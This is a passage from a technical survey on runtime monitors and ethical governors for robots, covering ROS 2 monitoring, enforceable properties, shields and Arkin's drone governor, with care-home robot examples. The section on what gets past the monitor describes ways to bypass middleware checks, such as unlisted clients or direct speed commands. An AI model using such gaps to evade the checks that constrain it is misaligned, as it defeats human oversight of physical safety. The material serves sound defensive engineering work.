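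The monitor reads copies of the messages and can't hold any back, so it performs runtime verification without enforcement. According to the documentation of Space ROS, a version of ROS 2 for space missions, users decide how to respond to a violation. Ogma 1.10.0, which Perez (2025) announced, generates components both for ROS and for F Prime, the software framework used for NASA's Mars helicopter.

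NASA's approach offers much stronger evidence that the monitor itself works. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for proving that a Copilot program and the C code generated from it raise the same alarms at the same steps. The tool exposed several bugs in Copilot, including one in a function that returns the sign of a number. For an input of zero, the Copilot program returned 0 but the C code returned 1. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified this way on drones, to warn of dangerous changes such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

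The proof relies on the C compiler and the tool's model of what compiled code does. It covers only the steps up to the alarm. Users write the function that responds to a violation, and Scott and colleagues have to assume that this function does not interfere with the monitor's memory. If an engineer extended a Copilot monitor to block messages, the proof would not cover the blocking.

### Why dropping a message does not stop the robot

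Driving to room 12 is a ROS action, and neither of the first two versions of ROSMonitoring could treat an action as one job. ROS 2 builds an action from three services and two topics (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019, *Actions*). The client uses one service to send the goal, one to request the result and one to cancel. The server, which does the job, publishes feedback on one topic and the status of its goals on the other. Each goal has a unique identifier that appears in all these messages.

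Suppose the task planner sends Nav2 the goal "room 12", Nav2 accepts it, and a monitor then finds a violation and drops Nav2's reply. The robot still drives to room 12, because Nav2 already has the goal. The monitor has only kept the planner from learning that the goal was accepted. Dropping later feedback also withholds information from the planner without stopping the robot. To stop an accepted goal through the protocol, a node has to send a cancellation request with the goal's identifier, and the server may refuse it. If the server accepts the request, it may still do some cleanup before it stops.

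If the monitor drops the goal request before it reaches Nav2, the robot stays where it is, but the planner never gets the reply it is waiting for. The monitor therefore has to reply to the planner itself, in the form the protocol prescribes.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, built a monitor that does this. The user names an action once in the configuration file, and the generator creates proxies for all five channels. The monitor adds the step, the action's name and the goal's identifier to each JSON event. It also keeps a list of accepted goals so it can match a feedback message to the request that started the job. Its response to a violation depends on the step where the violation occurs. The last column of the table follows from how the protocol works.

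| Where the violation occurs | What the monitor does | What happens to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Goal request | Replies "rejected" without contacting the server | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance of the goal | Requests cancellation, waits for the answer, then replies "rejected" | It may have started, and stops only if the server agrees |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message | It stops only if the server agrees |
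| Request for the result | Replies "status unknown" without contacting the server | It continues |
| Result | Replies "aborted" | It is already over |
| Request to cancel | Replies "rejected" without contacting the server | It continues |
| Server's reply to a cancellation | Repeats the cancellation request and replies "rejected" to the client | It stops only if the server agrees |

Rejecting the goal request is the only response that reliably prevents the action, so wherever possible designers should write properties that the oracle can evaluate at that step.

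Some of the other replies keep the protocol running but are untrue, and other software will plan on the basis of them. If the robot has delivered the water and the result violates a property, the planner receives the status "aborted" and may well send the robot out with a second glass. If the server refuses to cancel a goal it has just accepted, the planner receives "rejected" while the robot is on its way.

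A rejection also comes without a reason, because in Biggs and colleagues' specification the reply to a goal request contains only the decision and a time. A planner therefore can't distinguish a goal that broke a norm from one rejected because Nav2 was busy, and it may retry or look for a workaround. The monitor publishes a separate error message when it rejects a goal, so a designer could have the planner subscribe to those messages.

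Blocking a cancellation could be useful in a care home. For example, a rule might allow only staff to call the robot back once it has set off to fetch help.

### An arm, a gripper and a moving base

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated robot with a wheeled base, an arm and a gripper. Nav2 moves the base, and a separate package called MoveIt 2 plans the arm's movements. Neither package takes account of the other. Nav2 will drive off with the arm stretched out, and MoveIt 2 will swing the arm while the robot is driving. The monitor receives traffic from both, so it can enforce rules about the combination. There are three:

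- P1: G(navigation request → arm stowed ∨ arm in carrying position)
- P2: G(arm request → not-(navigation active))
- P3: G(gripper-opening request → not-(navigation active))

G means that the statement in brackets holds at every point of the run, and ∨ means "or". The stowed position folds the arm close to the body. The carrying position is also compact, but it lets the gripper hold an object without blocking the robot's laser scanner.

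The oracle has to compute these predicates from the messages. It derives "arm stowed" from the joint angles. "Navigation active" is true from when Nav2 accepts a goal until Nav2 reports that the goal has ended, so the monitor needs its list of accepted goals.

In the first scenario, the arm is stowed and Nav2 receives a goal five metres away. P1 allows the goal, and the robot sets off. During the drive, a request to unfold the arm arrives. The monitor applies P2 and blocks the request before it reaches the arm's controller, whereas without the monitor the arm unfolds while the robot is moving. The robot keeps driving, and the monitor allows the same request once the robot has reached its goal.

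In the second scenario, the robot picks up a box and sets off with its arm in the carrying position. After two metres, it receives a request to open the gripper. When the monitor is running, P3 applies and the gripper stays closed; otherwise the box falls to the floor. Paltrinieri and Ferrando did not have to change Nav2, MoveIt 2 or the controllers for either result.

Both scenarios test the top row of the table, where the monitor rejects a request before the server receives it. No navigation request arrives while the arm is extended, so P1 has nothing to reject. Paltrinieri and Ferrando leave experiments on cancellation, late feedback and server failures for future work. The design is weakest in these cases because enforcement depends on the server's cooperation, and they are also the cases with the least evidence.

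The three properties also allow one dangerous sequence of requests. If the robot is standing still with its arm stowed and receives a request to unfold the arm, P2 allows it because the robot isn't navigating. If a navigation request arrives a moment later, before the joints have moved noticeably, P1 allows that too because the arm still counts as stowed. The robot then drives off with its arm unfolding, and the monitor doesn't intervene because neither request violated a property. A fourth property that rejects navigation requests while an arm movement is active would prevent this.

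Paltrinieri and Ferrando note that a robot may still be holding a fixed handle after its grasping action has finished. Driving off would then be unsafe, even though no arm action is running. They suggest combining the monitor with a model of the robot's current condition.

### What interception costs

To measure the monitor's overhead, Paltrinieri and Ferrando replaced the robot with a server that computes Fibonacci numbers. A client sends a goal for a sequence of a certain length, and the server publishes the growing sequence as feedback and returns it as the result. They varied the number of client-server pairs from 1 to 20, the number of goals per pair from 1 to 20 and the sequence length from 2 to 20. They ran each of the resulting 7,600 conditions five times with the monitor and five times without it.

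Runs with the monitor took a median of 6.52 times as long as runs without it. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 0.877 seconds without the monitor and 8.766 seconds with it. With a single client-server pair, each additional goal added about 5 to 8 milliseconds. Across all conditions, the median added time per goal rose from 5.45 milliseconds for the shortest sequences to 16.80 milliseconds for the longest.

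We can infer very little about a real robot from the slowdown, because the jobs in the benchmark are so short. In that largest condition, an unmonitored goal takes about 2 milliseconds, so almost any check would multiply its duration. A robot driving five metres at half a metre per second takes 10 seconds, and another 8 milliseconds would lengthen the trip by less than a thousandth.

A real drive produces more feedback, however, and every feedback message goes to the oracle. The longest sequences produce 18 more feedback messages than the shortest and take about 11 milliseconds longer, or roughly 0.6 milliseconds per extra message. At ten feedback messages a second, a 10-second drive would add about 60 milliseconds of checking. Most of that would not delay the robot, since it keeps driving while the monitor handles its feedback.

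The benchmark figures measure only the time that interception takes, because the oracle always approves and evaluates no property. A check like P2 would add little time, but a theorem prover like the one Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose could take far longer than everything else combined.

The benchmark also omits simultaneous traffic. It sends one goal at a time, whereas a working robot has several jobs and many sensors active at once. All of a monitor's channels take turns using one connection to the oracle, so an urgent cancellation may have to wait behind routine feedback. In an older test by Ferrando and colleagues, one monitor easily handled 1,000 messages a second. At 5,000, the system took almost four times as long, and delays could reach several seconds. In that time, a robot moving at half a metre per second could travel a couple of metres past the door where it should have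 stopped. Splitting the work among ten monitors cut the added time at that rate from about 270% to 9%, but even ten were not enough at 10,000 messages a second.

This is a reason to check goals, which are infrequent, rather than the rapid streams of numbers closer to the motors. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to rewrite the monitor in C++ with a built-in oracle, which may well make it much faster.

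### What gets past the monitor

A monitor in ROS 2 falls well short of complete mediation, the requirement that no action reaches the motors unchecked. The most direct way to bypass it is through an omission in the configuration file, where the user lists the clients whose requests the generator should reroute. The server keeps its original name, so if someone later installs a new planning program and forgets to list it, the program's goals go straight to Nav2. COLT, the empathy module in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's parable, would have been this kind of late addition.

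A program can also move the robot without using an action. For example, a joystick node can publish speed commands directly to the base while Nav2 has no goal. "Navigation active" is then false, so P2 allows the arm to unfold even though the robot is moving. The monitor also misses the final motor commands, because they are not ROS messages.

ROSRV did better on the first point because every node had to register with RVMaster, so a new program came under the monitor without anyone listing it. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that ROSRV identified computers by their network addresses, which an attacker can fake, and that it couldn't tell a hostile program from a trusted one on the same computer. They also had not formally verified the system. Their approach doesn't carry over to ROS 2, which has no Master to replace.

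Designers can close part of the gap with ROS 2's existing access-control policies. If the policy allows only the monitor to send goals to Nav2 and only Nav2 to publish speed commands, a forgotten client gets no response, and someone will soon notice. The same division of labour seemed best for the ethical substrate, but here the monitor checks only goals. Once it has let a goal through, Nav2 chooses the path, which may cross a forbidden room even when the destination is permitted.

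If the monitor crashes, new goals from the rerouted clients can't reach the server, because those clients have no other connection to it. A goal that Nav2 has already accepted continues, and the monitor can no longer cancel it.

### When the rule is about consent

P1 to P3 are safety rules, and they suit this kind of monitor unusually well. Each one forbids something, applies at the moment of a request, and depends on facts that the robot measures or reports anyway. The care home's rule about closed rooms can take the same form:

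G(request to enter a closed room → the occupant has consented)

The monitor could enforce a rule about entering rooms with consent if it had the necessary predicates. A navigation goal contains only coordinates, so the oracle would need a map to determine whether they lie inside a room, and a recent sensor reading to determine the state of the door. Joint angles don't indicate consent, so another program must publish it as true or false. If that program misclassifies a cough as a yes, the monitor will let the robot in and record the entry as compliant.

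*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* uses a separate component to convert sensor data into conditions such as "the user has physical issues resulting from the exercises". Its main experiment ran on ROS 2, but a test program supplied random values for these conditions in place of the robot's perception. This is a fair test of whether an enforcer applies its rules correctly, but it provides no evidence that a robot can recognise distress.

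Ethical rules also often require the robot to act, perhaps by a deadline. After the thud in room 12, a rule might require the robot to alert a nurse within 30 seconds. If the planner does nothing, no message passes through the proxies, and the monitor has nothing to reject, cancel or withhold. An oracle with a clock could detect the missed deadline, but none of the responses in the table would alert the nurse.

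The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* therefore outputs a list of obligations, such as alerting a nurse or showing the next exercise, which another component turns into tasks for the robot's own software to carry out. This means the enforcer initiates actions as well as checking them, and the actions it initiates can also be dangerous. If it orders the arm to open the door of room 12 while the base is still rolling, the safety monitor should reject the order under P2. A robot with both ethical and safety rules needs the safety monitor downstream of the ethical enforcer. The enforcer also needs a way to detect that its order failed and retry once the robot has stopped.

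## Which norms a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only reject, cancel or withhold messages can keep a gripper closed during a drive, but it can't make a robot alert a nurse. This follows from a result Schneider proved for security checks on ordinary computers in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The result applies to any system whose actions pass through a check.

A trace is the sequence of events in one run of the robot, such as *knock, enter, leave*, and a property is a yes-or-no test on a single trace. Some norms are not properties. A care home may want its robot to be as patient with a resident who mumbles as with one who speaks clearly, but you can't tell from a single conversation whether it is, because the answer depends on how long the robot would have waited for someone else.

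An enforcer receives the trace that the robot's software proposes and outputs the trace that the robot executes. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) sets two conditions for an enforcer. It must be sound, so that every output satisfies the property being enforced, and transparent, so that a proposed trace that already satisfies the property comes out unchanged or as an equivalent trace. A property is enforceable if some enforcer meets both conditions. Without the transparency condition, a monitor could uphold every prohibition by blocking all actions.

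### Why halting enforces only "never"

Schneider's monitors respond to a violation only by stopping the system just before the violation happens. He describes them as security automata, which have a set of states and a list of the steps allowed in each. In his example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step. Reading a file moves it to a second state that doesn't allow sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send. A care home could use the same two states to keep a robot from transmitting anything after it has filmed inside a bedroom.

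Automata like this can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Liveness properties state that something good eventually happens. The definitions are:

- **Safety:** every trace that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- **Liveness:** every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"Never enter without consent" is a safety property. The trace *knock, enter* violates it at the second event, and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. A halting monitor stops the robot after *knock*, before it enters, so the shortened trace complies.

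"Every call for help eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the robot. After the trace *call, drive, drive*, the robot has not answered but still could. If the monitor halts it now, the call stays unanswered for good, even though the robot may have been about to answer. If the monitor keeps waiting, the robot may drive around forever without answering.

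### Events that nobody can block

There are also safety properties that a halting monitor can't enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because a wait that is too long can't be undone, but the monitor can't enforce it by halting the program because time keeps passing. The monitor can enforce the rule if the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds.

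Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general condition. They divide events into those that the enforcer can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their rules show the difference:

- After a failure, there must be no login for three time units. In the trace *fail, tick, login*, the violation is the login, which the monitor can prevent.
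- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. In the trace *request, tick, tick, tick, tick*, the violation is the fourth tick, which the monitor can't prevent.

A halting monitor can therefore enforce a property only if every violation happens at an event that it controls.

In a care home, people cause many of the events that a monitor can't control. For example, suppose a robot must never *be* in a room without the occupant's consent. If a resident consents, the robot enters, and the resident then withdraws consent, the norm is broken, and no software can prevent that. A designer can fix this by rewriting the norm so that only the robot's own actions can violate it. The robot must never enter without consent, and if consent is withdrawn, it may do nothing except leave. This version still doesn't make the robot leave, which would require a deadline and an enforcer that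 can start a movement.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues can also suppress an action or insert one that the program never requested. With suppression, the monitor can hold actions back, let the program continue as if they had succeeded, and release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, the monitor can withhold each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then let both through.

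By holding back actions and releasing them later, edit automata can enforce nearly every renewal property. An endless trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually run an audit". Edit automata cannot enforce other liveness properties. For example, a robot that must eventually close every cupboard it opens may always open the next one before closing the last. It closes every cupboard, but they are never all shut at once, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it has held back.

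The method also requires actions that the monitor can fake. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email and then wait for the reply. A robot's monitor has the same problem most of the time. If it pretends that the robot has released a glass of water, the planner will soon detect that the glass is still in the gripper. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies software agents whose actions are irreversible, such as transferring money. Ray proves that a check before each action can then enforce only safety properties, even if the check can substitute a different action. The rule about payments and confirmations becomes unenforceable, because the monitor can't reverse a payment, and blocking it would disrupt a program that was about to confirm.

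Insertion is more useful for a robot if the norm has a deadline. If the robot must alert a nurse within 30 seconds of a thud, an enforcer can wait until the 29th second and send the alert itself if the robot hasn't. That satisfies both conditions, because a robot that alerts the nurse in time never triggers the insertion. Without a deadline, the enforcer has no last moment at which to step in. It must also be able to carry out the inserted action, which is easy if the action is sending a message but much harder if it is fetching someone.

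For physical motion, the enforcer has to calculate when the last moment is. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, do this for a car that must stay more than 10 metres behind the one in front. Their enforcer has equations for the car's motion and an allowed range of distances for each driving mode. Acceleration, for example, requires a gap of at least 100 metres. In a worked example with a faulty controller, the gap starts at 95 metres, and the enforcer intervenes four times:

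1. It delays a command to accelerate from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres.
2. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres again. The controller has issued no command, so the enforcer inserts one to hold the speed.
3. At 9 seconds it suppresses another command to accelerate.
4. At about 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to slow down.

The car in front drives at a constant 50 km/h. A resident with a walking frame is much less predictable, so an enforcer for a care robot would need wider margins.

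### A hand on a patient's arm

Suppose a robot is helping a patient out of a chair, and she has put part of her weight on the hand supporting her forearm. The force on her arm exceeds the permitted limit, so a halting monitor stops the robot. If the motors lock, the hand keeps pressing too hard, and if they lose power, she may fall. The best response is probably to lower her slowly into the chair while easing the grip, but that takes several seconds of careful movement, and no later command can undo any bruising that has already occurred.

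The theory of halting monitors assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is not true for a robot that is holding someone up. In Ray's model, a blocked action becomes a "no-op" with no external effect, so blocking can never break a safety property.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, consider programs that interact with their surroundings continuously, in steps. Their enforcer can't halt the program, delay an event or take back what it has already released. It must output something immediately at each step, and if the program's own output would break the property, the enforcer substitutes one that would not. This works only if at least one acceptable output always exists. With the patient halfway out of the chair, there may be none left, so the enforcer should have intervened before the lift began.

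### Shields and trusted controllers

A shield makes that earlier intervention possible for a learned policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a function that gives each state a set of allowed actions. If the policy's choice is in the set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot takes an allowed action, such as the one the policy rates highest.

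To build a shield, software needs a model of how actions change the world. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that combines such a model with a safety property and computes a risk for every pair of state and action. If r(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state after taking action a in state s, a simple shield allows

{a : r(s, a) ≤ δ}

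where δ is the largest risk that the designer accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting a patient with a weak grip ends in a fall 4% of the time even if the robot does everything right afterwards, while waiting for a nurse does so 0.1% of the time. With δ at 1%, the shield rules out the lift before it starts. With δ at zero, it would rule out both actions.

The tool's demonstration includes a simulated agent crossing slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training, while shielded agents had only a few.

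A shield's reliability depends on its model, and a model of a frail person's balance will be rough. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for this by replacing each unknown probability with a range that very likely contains the true value. It then treats the problem as a game against an adversary who picks the worst value in each range. This is safer, but a wide range can cause the shield to block ordinary help as too dangerous.

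The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the whole controller instead of single actions. It switches between a capable controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple one that engineers trust. It has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system to safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a learned recovery policy takes over when the normal policy is likely to enter an unsafe state.

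For the patient in the chair, the trusted controller could be a routine that lowers her gently back onto the seat. This works as long as the seat is beneath her. Once she has taken three steps, the robot needs a different routine, which engineers must also verify. Simplex suits norms about force and balance, where engineers can test whether the fallback works. There is no fallback that everyone would trust for the robot outside room 12 after the thud. Waiting in the corridor and calling the staff comes closest, but it could delay help for a resident on the floor by several minutes.

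### Preventing violations or responding to them

All of these mechanisms are meant to make violations impossible. Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems (groups of software agents that share a set of norms) call this regimentation. The alternative is sanction, where an agent can break the norm but then faces a consequence. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat the choice between the two as a design problem in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*.

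*Governing Governance* (2017) argues against regimentation because it requires a hard constraint that someone can build and ignores emergencies in which an agent must break a norm, such as a speed limit. The work therefore uses norms that agents can violate, backed by further norms that apply after a violation. A passenger who boards a train without a ticket owes a fine, and a guard should remove one who refuses to pay. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes that regimentation also reduces autonomy. For a robot, this matters mainly because a planner with fewer options may have no good one left.

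Sanctioning needs only a monitor that detects violations, so it can also cover deadlines and other norms that a monitor can't enforce by halting the robot. A fine has no effect on a robot, so the sanction has to apply to something that can change, such as a policy in training, the robot's permissions, or the company that sells it. Sanctions also follow the violation, which is too late to prevent the patient's bruised arm.

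Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose separating the monitoring of behaviour from a later assessment of what kind of disobedience it was. In some cases the system imposes a sanction but also logs the violation as a sign that the norm may need reform. For example, the staff might take away the care robot's permission to open doors if it opens the door of room 12 and finds a suitcase on the floor, but they should probably rewrite the rule it broke if it finds the resident there.

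Regimentation seems right for the limit on grip force, where one violation can injure someone and good exceptions are hard to imagine. The closed door is a harder case because intruding on a resident is wrong, but a robot that physically can't enter can't help in the one situation where everyone would want it to.

### From joint angles to consent

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues warn that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice. The proofs assume that the monitor has the correct truth value of every predicate in the norm. For a care robot, the practical obstacle is often determining whether a predicate is true.

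A monitor can use joint angles to check whether "the arm is folded", as in Paltrinieri and Ferrando's experiment. A sensor can fail, but nobody disputes what the angles mean. There is no similar formula for checking whether "the resident has consented", and even a clear yes may mean little if a confused resident says yes to everything.

Even plain physical predicates must be defined carefully. Schneider notes that his rule about files works only if the predicate "send" covers every way of sending a message, even obscure ones. "Enter" has the same problem, because a robot can keep its wheels in the corridor while its arm or camera goes through the doorway.

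Ray separates predicates that software can check exactly, such as whether a user has revoked access, from those that need a fallible judge, such as whether an email contains personal information. A fallible judge can miss violations or block permitted actions, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Ray uses a classic result in statistics to show that, for any given rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no combination of judges can beat with the same information.

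Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot asks 1,000 times to enter a room and residents refuse 100 times. Its software mistakes 5% of refusals for consent and 10% of consents for refusals. The robot then enters five rooms against the occupant's wishes and stays out of 90 where it was welcome. To reduce both errors, the robot needs more information, such as the answer to a follow-up question.

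Blocking an action can also change what happens next, and Ray shows that tests without the check may not predict how well the check works in use. If the planner retried after every rejection and the errors were independent, a resident who refused ten times would have a 40% chance of being misread at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice the same person probably gets misread in the same way each time, so the figure would be lower, but limiting repeated requests is still sensible.

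A designer can avoid the judge by putting a button beside the bed and letting the robot in only after someone presses it. The monitor can enforce that rule reliably. The staff then decide whether pressing the button amounts to consent, since they know which residents understand what it does.

### LabGuard: from written rules to checks

Someone also has to turn the written rule into a predicate. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, automate this step for robots in chemistry laboratories, where the rules come from manuals and hazard statements. A language model translates each rule into a record with six fields. For hydrochloric acid, the sentence "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" becomes:

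| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Predicate | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Intervention | Block |

A compiler converts records into monitors and rejects any that it can't turn into a working check. When the robot's controller proposes an action, the relevant monitors check it against the current state of the laboratory, and the system passes, modifies or blocks it. The language model runs beforehand and is not part of the control loop.

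For training and testing, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules and paraphrased them to get 812 examples. On rules from a kind of source not used in training, the best version of the model scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule applies to, but it reproduced the exact predicate only 23.1% of the time. The second figure somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because exact matching can count an equivalent predicate as an error if it is worded differently.

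Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated episodes with monitors from the trained language model, compared with 39.5% with monitors from the same model before training. Robots had monitors in both cases, so the difference measures the effect of better translation, not the benefit of having monitors. Simple pattern matching did better than the untrained model, with unsafe events in 34.2% of episodes.

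A separate test used 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and raised seven false alarms. Monitors built from perfect, human-checked records caught 54. The 16 they missed involved hazards that the system has no type of check for, such as reactions that give off heat. So 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses came from translation errors, and better translation would not have prevented the other 16.

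In another experiment, a poorly trained robot had to pour a liquid in a scenario designed to provoke accidents. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. A filter that limits only speeds, joint positions and the working area cut them to 0.9 when used alone. Much of the protection therefore came from numerical checks that require no understanding of chemistry.

All the experiments were run in simulation, where the software tracks what each container holds. A real robot would have to find out whether a clear liquid is water or acid. LabGuard converts sentences into predicates but does not specify how a robot would compute them from its sensors. A rule about consent would face both problems, and there is no registry of gestures that count as consent comparable to LabGuard's registry of incompatible chemicals.

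### Five norms for a care robot

| Norm | Kind of property | What an enforcer can do | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive with the arm extended | Safety, and the robot controls the violation | Reject the request to drive | Middleware |
| Never grip a patient too hard | Safety, but the patient can cause the violation by moving | Limit the force and switch early to a trusted controller | Motor controller |
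| Never enter a closed room without consent | Safety, with a predicate that needs judgement | Block entry, as reliably as the software recognises consent | Separate layer above the middleware |
| Alert a nurse within 30 seconds of a suspected fall | Safety, but the clock causes the violation | Insert the alert before the deadline | Separate layer with its own clock |
| Eventually return whatever it borrows from a resident | Liveness | Very little until someone adds a deadline | Planner |

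The grip limit belongs at the lowest level, in the motor controller, which can react within milliseconds and needs only a force reading to enforce the limit. Checking for consent requires information about people and rooms, which the motor controller doesn't have.

A care home could make the norm about returning borrowed things enforceable by setting a deadline of 8 p.m. Shortly before then, the enforcer would send the robot back to room 12 with the resident's reading glasses. If the resident has gone to bed and closed the door, the robot will break either that norm or the norm about consent.

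## Governors that judge actions before they are carried out

A robot that must either keep a resident's glasses overnight or open a closed door has to compare two courses of action, which a filter on messages can't do. A governor is a separate component that judges proposed actions on ethical grounds before the robot carries them out. It usually sits between the software that picks goals and the software that drives the motors, and engineers can add it without rewriting the planner. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces such components back to the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin designed for armed military robots.

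### A second opinion before firing

Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated drone in 2009. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. They described it as largely a bolt-on component between the robot's control system and its actuators, and its purpose was to force a second opinion before any lethal action. When the control system proposes an attack, the governor works through five steps:

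1. It turns sensor and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It retrieves the active constraints. Each one is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a description in English and a logical formula.
3. It tests the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it suppresses the attack.
4. It tests the obligations. If none of them requires the attack, it suppresses the attack too.
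5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other damage. If even that damage is too high for the target's military importance, it suppresses the attack.

After the governor suppresses an attack, the drone resumes its mission and the governor reports the responsible constraint to the planner. The last step can also replace the proposed strike with a less destructive one.

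An "obligation" in this design only lets through an attack that the control system has already proposed; it never initiates one. Ordinary deontic logic permits whatever isn't forbidden. This design is stricter, which is sensible for a weapon, and permits an attack only when there is an obligation and no prohibition.

For the demonstration, Arkin's group set the control system to attack every enemy it identified, so all restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed the attack because cemeteries count as cultural property. In another it found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor selected a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor allowed this because a table in the prototype permitted low collateral damage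 for a target of that importance. The designers called the table's values hypothetical, but any real version would need such a table and would enforce whatever values someone entered.

The prototype also assumes that the drone can distinguish combatants from civilians and reliably estimate how certain it is, an assumption that two simulated scenarios can't test.

A veto suits this drone better than it suits the care robot outside room 12, because the drone can almost always hold its fire and fly on.

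### Simulating the outcome

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, built a governor that compares the consequences of several actions, including doing nothing. Their ethical layer has one module that generates candidate actions, another that simulates the outcome of each, and a third that scores the outcomes. A fourth module, which they left out of the trials, would explain the choice to people.

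They tested the layer with two small humanoid robots, both of the Nao model, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. The blue robot had the ethical layer, and the red one played a human. Two tables served as destinations, and the experimenters could declare either one dangerous. About once a second, the layer did the following:

1. It inferred from the direction of the human's gaze which table the human was heading for, and assumed a straight path.
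2. It listed five possible destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points along the human's path. If the human was standing still, it listed only the tables.
3. It extrapolated both paths for each destination. If the robot and the human would come within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop there.
4. It scored each outcome.
5. If the best score exceeded the worst by more than 0.2, it sent the robot to the best destination.

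The score for either the robot or the human was

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres. The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre, so it punishes closeness steeply and then levels off.

The rule for combining the scores follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans before obeying them, and obeying them before self-protection. The total is the sum of the two scores if the human is safe and has given no order, and the human's score alone otherwise. Vanderelst and Winfield used these laws as a familiar example and did not expect them to suit real applications.

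| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot starts towards the dangerous table on its own account | Went to the safe table |
| The human orders it to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table |
| The human walks towards danger | Blocked the human, although this took it closer to the danger itself |
| The human walks towards danger after ordering the robot to the other table | Blocked the human first, then carried out the order |

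The total left out the robot's own safety, so both destinations scored the same. The layer therefore didn't intervene, and the robot obeyed the dangerous order.

These trials were much easier for the robot than working in a care home would be. Overhead cameras tracked both robots' positions, and Vanderelst and Winfield slowed the "human" to about 3 centimetres a second, while the other robot moved at 8, to give that robot more room to intercept it. A healthy adult walks at more than a metre a second. The results are good evidence that the layer picks the intended action when its predictions are roughly right, but they don't show that a robot could intercept a real person.

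In another test, two humans walked towards two dangerous tables, and the robot went to the slower human, who was further from danger. A sensible rescuer would have stopped the human closest to danger and then tried to reach the other. The layer chose the single move with the highest total score and did not evaluate sequences of two rescues. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, although they had written every rule in the layer.

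### When the planner has no good option

A governor that can only veto actions is limited to those the planner proposes. Suppose the robot is outside room 12 and, after the thud, its planner proposes only entering the room or returning to the charging station. If the governor blocks entry, the robot returns to the charging station. Calling through the door or alerting a nurse would be better, but the planner proposed neither.

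One remedy is to have the planner propose everything the robot could do. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, point out that this worked in an earlier experiment only because the researchers had divided a small arena into a grid. It also means changing the planner, which gives up much of the benefit of a separate layer. Their own layer first simulates the planner's proposals. If the human ends up too close to danger in every simulation, a module inside the layer adds three points where the robot could intercept the human, and the layer simulates those too.

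Bremner and colleagues also replaced the total score with an ordered comparison. The layer first compares how far each option keeps the human from danger, then how well it carries out a human's order, and then how far it keeps the robot from danger. A later criterion counts only if the options tie on the earlier ones, and two options tie if both meet a set threshold. A care home could settle the case of the reading glasses by ranking consent above returning borrowed things on time, and the robot would then keep the glasses until morning.

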